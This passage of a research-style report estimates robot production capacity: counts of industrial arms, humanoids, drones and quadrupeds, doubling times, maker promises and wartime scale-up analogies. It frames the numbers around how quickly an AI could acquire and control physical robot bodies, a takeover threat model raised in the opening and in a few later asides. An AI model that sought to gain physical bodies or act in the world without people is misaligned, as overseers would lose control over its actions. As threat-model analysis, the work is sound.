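# Robot production capacity and how fast an AI could acquire physical bodies at scale

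## Robot bodies, stocks and doubling times

Robot production capacity is the number of robots that the world's factories can build in a given time. It matters to the study of advanced AI because software can change the physical world only through machines or through people acting on its behalf. To act without people, an AI would need a great many machines, and these take time to build. If a very capable AI existed tomorrow, how many machines could it act through, and how soon could there be many more?

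Estimates of humanoid robot production range from a few million a year by 2030 to a billion a year shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. These estimates are hard to compare without first establishing which machines an AI could use, how many of them exist, and what doubles when someone claims that robots would double every year.

### What counts as a robot body

The term "robot body" here means any machine through which software can move or change physical things, including arms fixed to a factory floor, wheeled robots from warehouse carts to vacuum cleaners, four-legged walking machines (quadrupeds), drones, and humanoids. This is broader than the usual technical definition. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the international vocabulary standard for robotics requires a degree of autonomy, so it excludes manipulators that a person steers remotely.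 This report includes them because an AI could do the steering.

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes the standard yearly count of robots. Its industrial figures cover only manipulators that run a stored task program, move along at least three axes and suit more than one application. They omit purpose-built equipment such as machine-tool loaders, circuit-board assembly machines and automated storage systems. They also omit the self-driving carts that carry goods around factories, which the federation classes as service robots. If a cart carries an arm, the federation counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot. The industrial count therefore understates how many machines software could move in a factory.

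That figure is much too high as a count of general-purpose bodies. The federation calls an arm "reprogrammable" if it can learn new motions without mechanical changes, and "multipurpose" even if it needs mechanical changes to take on a different application. The arm also comes without a hand, since the standard does not count the gripper, torch or spray gun at its end as part of the manipulator. Somebody has to choose that tool, mount it and build a workstation around it. A system integrator, a company that combines robots with conveyors, machine tools and other equipment into a working installation, often does this work. *Robots Grow in Numbers*, from the engineering society ASME, put the full installed cost at typically three to four times the price of the robot, so most of the money goes into fitting the arm to its job.

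A typical industrial arm is bolted to the floor, often inside a safety cage, and repeats one set of motions on parts that arrive where its program expects them. An AI that took control of a spot-welding arm could change how well it welds or stop it, but could not send it across the hall to repair a pump. Many mobile machines, such as drones and warehouse carts, could reach the pump but have nothing to repair it with. Humanoids appeal to investors largely because they promise to both move around and handle objects. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that factories built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

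The limits of the fixed arm matter less inside a factory, where the work comes to the machine, and factories are the important setting for growth. Denain and Rivière point out that robotic arms already help manufacture other robots. An AI that wanted more bodies could make good use of arms that would be nearly useless to it for anything else, provided that a person or a machine had set up the production line.

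### How many there are

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and they installed more than 600,000 new ones during the year, a rise of 11%. These figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Robots are still few compared with human workers. In November 2026 the federation put the global average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 (*Press Releases*, 2026). South Korea, the most automated country, has about one for every nine.

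The machines are also concentrated in a few places. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, while the United States, in second place, installed about 38,500. China's electrical and electronics industry alone installed 96,400 (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026), more than the United States and Japan combined installed across all industries. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in Chinese plants. A rapid expansion of robot production would therefore probably begin in China, whether people or an AI directed it.

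Counts of service robots are rougher than counts of industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%. Nearly half of them, 117,500, move goods in warehouses, factories and hospitals or on delivery routes. The next largest groups are robots that guide visitors and robots that clean floors. The total covers only a sample of 238 suppliers and is not scaled up to the whole industry, so the true figure must be higher. The same survey counted sales of 34.2 million consumer robots, most of them household machines.

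Denain and Rivière sorted the world's output by form instead of by customer, and estimated how quickly each kind had been growing:

| Kind of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months (3.5 years) |
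| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months (2.7 years) |

Their figure for arms is a little below the federation's, which appeared five months later, but the gap is too small to affect anything that follows. The federation had previously forecast only 575,000 installations for 2025, and Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a compilation of public statistics, repeats that forecast.

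By this estimate, the world built about 50 million robot bodies in 2025, and about 99% of them were wheeled robots or drones. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. An AI with access to all of these bodies would have many cameras but few ways to handle objects. Robot arms, which can handle objects, show the slowest growth in the table. Quadrupeds show the fastest, but they started from a few thousand units a year, and such growth is easier to sustain from 5,000 units than from 500,000. Quadruped makers also benefited from a steep fall in prices. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree, undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and a basic model now costs about $1,600. Denain and Rivière still regard the quadruped trend as fairly reliable, because buyers want the machines for inspection, security and surveillance, not just for research or display.

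Growth in a mature category can also speed up again. Robot arms went through a long plateau before China's manufacturing expansion set off new growth in the 2010s.

### Stock, production and capacity

Four quantities recur in the debate, and one can be large while another is small. The *operational stock* is the number of robots in use at a given time. *Annual production* is the number that factories build in a year. It differs from orders, which customers can cancel, and slightly from shipments and installations, because a robot may spend months in transit, in a warehouse or at an integrator's workshop before it starts work. *Nameplate capacity* is the yearly output that a factory's owner says it can reach. A plant with a nameplate capacity of 50,000 that builds 2,000 robots adds 2,000 to the stock. The *doubling time* is how long any one of these three quantities takes to double, so a doubling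 time is meaningful only if the quantity is specified.

Stock and production are linked by simple bookkeeping. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the robots installed, minus the robots retired. The federation does not headline retirements, but its other figures imply them. The stock at the end of 2024 was 4,663,773, according to Scheuter's *Foreword* (2025) to the federation's yearbook. Growth of 9% brings that to about 5,084,000, a gain of 420,000. Installations, at 11% above the 542,076 of 2024, came to about 602,000. The difference, some 180,000 robots, must have left service during 2025. (Using the rounded figure of 5 million for the new stock would give about 265,000, which shows how sensitive the sum is to rounding.)

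The 180,000 retirements are inferred from an assumption about how long robots last. As Müller explains, the federation has no direct observations of how many robots are running. Except in Japan, where the national association supplies its own figure, the federation adds up the last twelve years of installations and assumes that every robot stops work after exactly twelve years. Under this rule, the robots that left the stock in 2025 were those sold in 2013. ASME gives sales for that year as 178,132, which is close to 180,000.

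The true stock could be noticeably higher or lower. A pilot study in 2000 suggested an average working life closer to 15 years, which would add three years' worth of old machines back to the count, or roughly half a million at the sales rates of the early 2010s. But Müller expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five years. Working life will matter more if production speeds up using cheap designs, because if robots wear out in four years, a quarter of the fleet must be replaced every year just to maintain its size.

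### Three doubling times

For a quantity that grows at a steady rate *g*, the doubling time is

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Take the industrial stock, which grew by 9% in 2025. Dividing 0.693 by 0.09 gives 7.7 years. Strictly, the formula calls for a continuous growth rate, and a rise of 9% from one year to the next corresponds to a continuous rate of ln 1.09, or 0.086, which gives 8.0 years. At slow rates the correction hardly matters. At fast ones it does: a stock that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, and anyone who put 1.00 into the formula would get a doubling time of eight months instead of twelve.

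The eight-year doubling time is projected from a single year's growth. The federation reports that the stock more than doubled in the past seven years, which is slightly faster and implies average annual growth of over 10%.

Annual robot production, measured by installations, took about a decade to double. The International Federation of Robotics (2025) reported 542,076 installations in 2024, more than twice the number ten years before. The federation's current forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 implies growth of between 7% and 8% a year and a doubling time of a little over nine years. The stock of robots has been doubling faster than production because it grows whenever installations exceed retirements, even if installations stay flat. If factories installed exactly 600,000 robots every year, production would never double, but the stock would still grow from 5 million to 7.2 million,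 equal to twelve years' worth of installations, before levelling off.

China Daily (2025) reported that China's stock of industrial robots passed 1 million in 2021 and 2 million in 2024, doubling in three years. But annual installations grew only 7% from 2023 to 2024, and at that rate they would take ten years to double. Using the stock's doubling time for China's robot-making capacity would therefore overstate the capacity's growth about threefold.

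When production accelerates, the error is in the opposite direction. If installations of industrial robots doubled every year from 2025 onwards, they would reach 1.2 million in 2026, 2.4 million in 2027 and 4.8 million in 2028. Leaving retirements aside, the stock would reach 6.3 million at the end of 2026 and 8.7 million at the end of 2027, and would pass twice its 2025 level only in the spring of 2028. The first doubling takes more than two years because the existing stock is so large compared with a year's output. After that, the growth rates of stock and installations converge, until the stock also doubles every year and half of the robots are less than a year old. If an AI started from today's stock, even a very fast build-up would look slow in its early years when measured by the total number of robots.

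The third doubling time, unlike the other two, is for an automated economy that builds its own machines. A robot factory that doubles its output today buys motors, steel, chips and electricity from an economy many thousands of times its size, and hires workers whom other employers trained. Quadruped makers could double production every ten months because this didn't require doubling the world's supply of copper or electricity. An economy of robots with no human labour to fall back on has no such outside source. To double, it must double its mines, smelters, power stations and gear factories along with the robots that run them, using only the output left after it replaces what wears out.

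A short doubling time for robot production is weak evidence about how fast a self-building economy could grow. It may show only that a small industry is taking a larger share of an existing supply, which it can do only until that share becomes large. Slow growth in the industrial stock is also weak evidence, because it may understate how fast the stock could grow. The 9% growth in 2025 reflects how many robot arms were worth buying and fitting to particular jobs, and manufacturers could presumably have bought more.

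There are four main views of what would happen if people, or an AI, wanted many more robots. Denain and Rivière, who assume that ordinary engineers and managers remain in charge, think the pace would depend on how long it takes to build factories and expand the supply of precision gears. On their view, output would reach a few million humanoids a year, perhaps ten million, by the end of 2030. Others argue that car plants, which already turn out complicated machines by the tens of millions, could switch to robots within a few years. A more radical view is that once robots can make robots, along with the factories and power stations behind them, the whole automated economy would double about once a year. Sceptics think that robots will for a long time be too limited, and customers and institutions too slow, for growth to move far from the industry's current rates.

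## How many humanoid robots are built and what makers have promised

Current humanoid output, the starting point for all four views, is small and disputed. Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 humanoids were built in 2025 and that annual production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. The available totals come from market-research firms, Chinese industry bodies and the makers, who do not all count the same machines or count them at the same point.

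### The 2025 baseline

Research firms' totals for humanoid robots in 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. Omdia put shipments at about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), while the International Data Corporation (IDC) put them at about 18,000 (CGTN, *IDC report*, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimated 16,000 installations (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Interact Analysis put production above 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024 (Wang, *Humanoid robot production surges*, 2026).

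MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the country built 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, which implies about 14,000 worldwide. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a Chinese report from March 2026 that put the country's shipments at 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide.

Part of the spread comes from timing, because robots are shipped and installed after they are built. If output doubles every six months, a count that lags production by one month is 11% lower. Some of it is error. Omdia credited Unitree, one of the two largest makers, with 4,200 units, but the company's later stock-market prospectus gives 5,511. Epoch's 16,000 is near the middle of the range and could be too high or too low by a quarter.

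### Conflicting counts for 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ more widely for the first half of 2026. The research firms' figures were fairly close. Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*), Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Two Chinese industry groups reported far more. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance reported over 30,000 units from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

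| Who counted | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Of which AgiBot | Of which Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | not given |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | not given | not given |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (China only) | not given | not given |

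The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES also used the 22,000 figure in a headline (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Counterpoint had published the same number ten days earlier, so this is probably the same count. AgiBot's claim of 9,700 shipments isn't an independent check either, because the company was citing Counterpoint.

The research firms broadly agree on the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, which together shipped between 14,000 and 17,000 units. If China shipped 40,000, its other makers must have shipped at least 23,000. Counterpoint finds only about 5,000 from all other makers worldwide, and the largest of them, Galbot, shipped about 1,100. The gap therefore comes from many smaller makers or from machines that the research firms don't count.

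The gap may come from machines that only some counts treat as humanoid. Some have arms and a torso on a wheeled base, but these alone are unlikely to explain the gap, since Counterpoint's AgiBot total includes the company's G series, which Gasgoo describes as wheeled. Size may matter more. By IDC's count, only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, and below the half-size models are small companion and educational robots that are close to toys. An organization that counted all of these could easily reach a higher total. But 廖 notes that neither the 40,000 report nor the March report disclosed how it counted shipments, so outsiders can't test this explanation or calculate a growth rate from the two figures.

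The makers' cumulative totals can be used to roughly check the research firms' estimates. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which fits Counterpoint's running count well. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree announced a total of about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August, excluding wheeled models. Since the whole world built fewer than 2,000 humanoids in 2024, about 10,000 of Unitree's must have been built in the first seven and a half months of 2026. That is somewhat faster than Counterpoint's 7,000 in six months, so the research firms may be slightly undercounting Unitree, but not by nearly enough to bring the world total to 40,000.

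In the newest figures, from early December, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. According to HumanoidMegaHub's summary of the data in *The global humanoid robot index*, AgiBot's share fell from 43% to 28.8%, so its shipments were roughly flat and other makers supplied the growth.

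Even if none had worn out, these 38,000 humanoids, the 16,000 from 2025 and the roughly 2,000 from 2024 would add up to perhaps 55,000 in operation. Factories have about 90 industrial robots for each humanoid.

### Built, shipped, sold and capacity

Company filings are the firmest evidence because they list production, shipments and sales separately, unlike headlines. Unitree's prospectus, which 廖 quotes, shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Some of the shipped robots had not yet passed the customer's acceptance check by the end of the year. Sales were 9% below production, so any of the three numbers would do for most purposes. Gasgoo's report gives a looser company figure of 6,500 units for 2025, which is 14% above the production in the prospectus, a larger gap than the one between production and sales.

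A maker's stated capacity can be much higher than the number of robots it delivers. UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that sells mainly to factories, recorded sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and said its capacity had reached an annualised rate of more than 6,000 by the end of the year. Capacity that arrives late in the year can add little to that year's sales. But Counterpoint puts UBTECH's deliveries over the following six months at only about 1,000 humanoids, when a plant running at 6,000 a year would have built 3,000.

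The word "humanoid" now covers machines that sell for very different prices. UBTECH's full-size models and related services brought in about 820 million yuan in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per robot. IDC's worldwide figures, $440 million in revenue from 18,000 units, average about $24,000 per robot. The cheapest humanoids in the news in 2026 cost around $3,000.

### The plants and milestones of 2026

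UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026) gives the plant's nameplate capacity as more than 10,000 humanoid robots a year and its design speed as one every ten minutes. Robot arms drive more than 2,000 screws into each robot, and humanoids load materials and stack pallets. UBTECH did not announce any firm orders or delivery dates with the opening.

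Another Chinese maker, EngineAI, opened a plant that it says can finish a robot every 15 minutes, or up to 35,000 a year. It would reach 35,000 only by running day and night all year. UBTECH's line is faster, at one robot every ten minutes, but its stated capacity is much lower. It would reach 10,000 robots after about 1,670 hours, less than a year of single shifts. EngineAI shipped somewhere between 150 and 500 robots in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

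Unitree plans a bigger expansion than either, with a plant to build 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year. Construction would take two years, so the plant can add little to output before 2028.

On 8 November PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, announced its 10,000th robot, 14 days after its 5,000th. These are consumer "personal robots" for homes, shops and classrooms. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that the two models start at 19,999 yuan, about $3,000, and that the first customers received theirs on 1 October. Doubling the total in two weeks doesn't necessarily mean that production is speeding up, although the company presented it as a sign of rapid growth. A new factory building a steady 2,500 robots a week would also go from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks. That pace is still remarkable, since it amounts to 130,000 robots a year.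 The world total for humanoids could soon depend largely on whether PrimeBOT's robots are counted.

### Tesla and the other American makers

Tesla has made the largest promises. In October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned a production line for a million Optimus humanoids a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Work at the company's plant in Fremont, California, began after Tesla removed the lines for two car models. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla expected production to start later that year.

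Tesla reported in October 2026 that the first production-quality robots had come off the line. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of the million-a-year line is in place, but Musk said it would need at least another year, possibly longer, to reach its intended rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Parts of the design are still changing. Musk named the AI, the hands and durability as the main problems, and one aim is a robot that does not wear out after a month. Customers outside Tesla should get their first robots around the end of 2027. Tesla also plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots for practising tasks, because it has no fleet of robots in the field that could collect training data the way its cars do.

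Tesla's quarterly report gave no production figure for Optimus and left its capacity blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The company is building a second line in Texas with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year. For comparison, Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026.

The other American makers are small. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). According to Le Fil Robotique, Figure and 1X have built robots by hand or in short runs, making tens or hundreds a year. Agility Robotics has had a dedicated factory, RoboFab, with a stated target of 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it builds 150 to 500.

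| Maker | What it promised | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | 10,000 a year from RoboFab | 150–500 a year, as of April 2026 |
| UBTECH | Capacity above 6,000 a year by the end of 2025 | 1,079 sold in 2025; about 1,000 delivered in the first half of 2026 |
| UBTECH | 2,000–3,000 of its Walker S model in 2026, raised to 5,000 by August | About 1,000 humanoids of all models in the first half of 2026 |
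| Tesla | October 2025: a million-a-year line by the end of 2026 | October 2026: most of the line installed, early production, no output published |
| Tesla | Mid-2026: production to start later in the year | Started by October 2026 |
| Tesla | October 2026: outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| EngineAI | 2026: up to 35,000 a year from its new plant | 150–500 shipped in 2025 |
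| Unitree | August 2026: a plant for 75,000 humanoids a year, after a two-year build | About 18,000 built in total by August 2026 |

Companies have mostly built the factories and production lines they promised, and Tesla may well have its million-a-year line by roughly the date Musk gave. But output from such lines falls short of their nameplate capacity, by a factor of three at UBTECH and twenty or more at Agility. Nameplate capacity is therefore a poor guide to the next year's output, though it indicates how much a maker could build if it had a settled design and enough customers.

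Analysts, by contrast, have lately forecast too few robots. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast that 510,000 humanoids would ship worldwide in 2030, and by October the firm had raised its forecast to 750,000.

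### Who buys them

Most customers do not yet buy humanoids to do a worker's job. Wang estimates that about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications and the rest went into research, data collection and entertainment. Most of the real-world applications were small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or ties between the maker and its suppliers.

The mix of uses had changed only a little by the first half of 2026. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments were for either entertainment and performance or research and data production, while 19% were for service and guidance, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore took about 4,000 humanoids in six months, which is fewer than the number of industrial robots they install every three days.

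More than 300 AgiBot robots perform and lead tours at a theme park in Hengqin, near Macau, and another 100 guide shoppers in ASDA stores. AgiBot's wheeled G2 works on a tablet inspection line at a factory in Nanchang, and Chinese companies rent out its small X2 for performances. Unitree sells mainly to universities and laboratories, and Leju, a smaller maker, supplies centres where humanoids generate data to train other humanoids. Part of today's demand therefore comes from the effort to make humanoids useful, and could shrink if that effort failed. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

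The reason someone bought a robot might not matter to an AI seeking physical bodies, because software can still control a robot bought to dance. But buyers who want robots for performances choose small, cheap models, which may lack both the strength and the hands needed for other work.

### What a six-month doubling proves

Denain and Rivière extend the trend of 2022–2025 to 2031 and arrive at about 75 million humanoids a year. They call this extrapolation much more speculative than the ones for other robots. The sum is easy to repeat. With a doubling time of *T* months, production in 2031, six years after the baseline, would be

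16,000 × 2^(72/*T*)

With a doubling time of *T* = 6 months, this gives 12 doublings and about 66 million robots. The published figure of 75 million implies a doubling time closer to 5.9 months, so rounding by three days changes the result by 9 million robots. A doubling time of nine months would give 4 million, and a year would give 1 million.

The number of humanoids in 2031 depends far less on the baseline, including whether PrimeBOT's robots count, than on how long the growth lasts. Starting from Omdia's 13,000 instead of Interact Analysis's 20,000 delays every later milestone by less than four months. The highest count for 2026 is slightly more than twice the lowest, a gap equal to between six and seven months of growth on this trend.

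So far production has nearly kept up with a six-month doubling, which would put the 2026 total at 64,000. Counterpoint's figure for the first nine months is 38,000, so reaching that total would take another 26,000 in the last quarter, 60% more than in the third. That would be hard but possible. In August Counterpoint projected over 50,000 for the year, while SAG expected almost 60,000. Zhang reports that China expects to build more than 100,000, presumably under a broader definition. The research firms assume that growth will slow sharply in later years. IDC's forecast of 750,000 for 2030 implies a doubling about every 11 months, whereas a six-month doubling would give 16 million.

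Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it starts from a small base, as with quadrupeds, and because purchases for research and marketing are a poor guide to demand for useful machines. They still give it some weight because humanoids have grown faster than many products did at a similar stage. Makers have also had little reason so far to invest in highly automated lines or better supply chains, so those gains are still available.

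The second reason is more important. Laboratories and theme parks could not absorb 75 million humanoids a year, so sales on that scale would have to go to customers who want the robots to do work. The record of such sales is very short. Wang estimates that they came to dozens of robots in 2024 and about 2,000 in 2025, and Counterpoint estimates that perhaps 4,000 were sold for factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026.

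## The view that new factories set the pace

Denain and Rivière suppose that within a few years humanoids, or arms on mobile bases, can do most of the manual tasks that people do, for much less money. Buyers would then want almost any number of robots, so sales would no longer depend on laboratories and theme parks, and capital would stop being a limit. They assume the world otherwise stays as it is, with human engineers, managers and workers running the expansion and robots not yet helping much to build more robots.

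A company can copy a program onto all its robots in a day, but it has to manufacture each robot. This view rests on past efforts by governments and companies to expand production of complicated goods as fast as they could. Even with the state paying, and sometimes with the country's survival at stake, building and equipping the factories took time. Denain and Rivière estimate robot production both from the growth achieved in those emergencies and from the factories, workers and parts that robots would need.

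### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière measure growth by an annual multiplier, which is one year's production divided by the previous year's. A multiplier of 1 means no growth, and 2 means production doubled. For six cases, they compare the multiplier before and after a demand shock (a sudden, very large rise in demand). The last column below divides the later multiplier by the earlier one.

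| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.65 |
| First-person-view (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

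Denain and Rivière conclude from these six cases that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable ones. Four of the six fall within that range, while synthetic rubber lies far above it and drones lie below it.

The drone multiplier of 1.32 is puzzling because it implies that production doubles only every two and a half years. Yet Denain and Rivière also report that makers of FPV drones (small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) went from craft workshops to more than 2 million units a year. The multiplier probably describes a much wider market, since it is close to the 1.29 implied by their estimate that output of all drones doubles every 33 months. FPV drones alone would probably rank near the top of the table.

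The wartime multipliers also average over very uneven growth, so they are a reasonable guide to the first three years after a shock but a poor one to the next ten. American factories built eleven times as many tanks in 1941 as in 1940, and 6.6 times as many in 1942 as in 1941. Output rose only 40% in 1943, then fell by almost half in 1944 because the army needed fewer tanks. Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns nearly quadrupled in 1942 and then stayed about level in 1943. Lack of demand can't explain that plateau, because the army was still losing them in huge numbers.

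The United States had to create its synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, as it would with useful humanoids. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, output of the main type rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944. Denain and Rivière treat the case partly as a warning, since the industry took four years to build even with government money. But officials delayed construction for much of that time. Field (2025) reports in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* that planners told President Roosevelt in September 1940 that the plants would take 18 months. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, thought the proposal reckless and cancelled the programme in February 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had begun building a plant for butadiene, the main ingredient.

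Construction went quickly once it started. At Institute, West Virginia, the first butadiene unit started production less than ten months after construction began, and the units that turned butadiene into rubber took seven months. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, nearly 7,000 people worked there at the peak, in twelve-hour shifts seven days a week.

Even so, the programme delivered less than half of the 400,000 tons planned for 1943. Field blames a late start and a poor choice of process. Planners had relied mainly on making butadiene from petroleum, which nobody had done on that scale. The three largest petroleum plants opened only in 1944 and ran below their rated capacity, while the plants that used alcohol ran above theirs. Then synthetic rubber began to pile up because manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber, which was running out. Robot makers could run into both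 problems. Tesla is equipping its factory before it has settled the robot's design, and a shortage of one kind of gearbox would stop a factory from finishing robots even if it had every other part.

### From wartime growth to robots

To apply the range to quadrupeds, start with their current doubling time of 10 months. The annual multiplier is

2^(12/10) = 2.30

A shock that accelerates growth by a factor of 1.4 raises this to 3.22, and one that accelerates it by 2.2 raises it to 5.05. To turn a multiplier *m* back into a doubling time in months:

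doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

This gives 7.1 months for the weaker shock and 5.1 months for the stronger one. Denain and Rivière give five to eight months. Their eight-month figure corresponds to an acceleration of only about 1.2, close to the drone case.

For arms, wheeled robots and drones, they estimate 10 to 16 months. These estimates depend much more on the method. Multiplying the multipliers has the same effect as adding a fixed amount, between 0.34 and 0.79 a year, to the continuous growth rate, whatever that rate was before. An industry that was not growing would double every 10 to 25 months. The doubling time for robot arms would fall from eight years to between 9 and 20 months. That is a big jump, but artillery shell production went from no growth to doubling about every 16 months. For drones, the method probably counts one shock twice, because the war in Ukraine has already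 raised the 2022–2025 trend.

Denain and Rivière assume that when the shock arrives at the end of 2027, factories will be building humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year, and the doubling time will have lengthened from six months to nine. Production is on course for that rate so far. Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to 64,000 a year, and if that rate doubled every nine months, it would pass 200,000 before the end of 2027.

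Production that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2.52 a year. If acceleration makes that factor 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, three years of compounding gives 9 to 34 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million. The same calculation gives 15 to 60 million quadrupeds a year. They estimate 150 to 600 million drones and wheeled robots a year, because production of these starts from a much higher level.

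### Building and staffing the factories

Denain and Rivière examine the factories themselves, because the historical method doesn't identify what would hold robot makers back. Most of the difficulty is in the production line rather than the building. Engineers have to install, test and adjust the machines while the staff learn to run them. Setting up a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months from start to finish, and they think 6 to 9 months is realistic if money is no object. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. American companies can save time by refitting an existing car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months.

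Their model for fast construction is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which they say went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Xinhua's *Tesla’s Shanghai Factory Begins Production Ahead of Schedule* (2019) has a similar figure, less than ten months to build the plant. But trial production is far below full production. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered its first cars from the plant on 30 December, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024). The plant completed its millionth car in August 2022 and its second million 13 months later. It averaged about 380,000 cars a year over its first two and a half years, and about 920,000 a year over the next 13 months.

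A robot factory begun in January 2028 on the same schedule would deliver its first robots at the end of that year, then average only about 40% of its later output until mid-2031. The pandemic probably slowed Tesla, and a humanoid factory might reach full output sooner. Still, the construction lag that matters for a 2030 forecast extends beyond the first finished robot. Ordinary plans are slower than Tesla's schedule. Unitree, which is also building in China, expects to spend two years on its new plant.

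To work out how much factory space robots need, Denain and Rivière use Agility's RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it could really manage 60% of the target:

6,000 humanoids / 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

RoboFab has built at most 500 humanoids a year, so nobody has yet run a plant at the assumed rate of 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. The figure is credible mainly because car factories build about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, and a car is much bigger than a humanoid. At 0.09, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres) of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

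A plant of that size takes about 2,000 people to build, so 20 of them would take 40,000. Denain and Rivière assume that running them would take between 40,000 workers (if the plants resemble battery factories) and 120,000 (if they resemble car factories). These figures may be much too low. RoboFab plans for 500 staff, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would mean about 790,000 workers across the 20 plants. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect large plants to need fewer people per robot, but 790,000 is more than six times their higher estimate.

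Even the higher number, 790,000 workers, would be only about 0.2% of the roughly 330 million manufacturing workers worldwide implied by the International Federation of Robotics' figures. Most of the jobs need no rare skills, and people could train for them while the factories were being built. Neither land nor labour would stop the world from building 10 million humanoids a year, but no amount of money would get the factories running next month.

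### The forecast for the end of 2030

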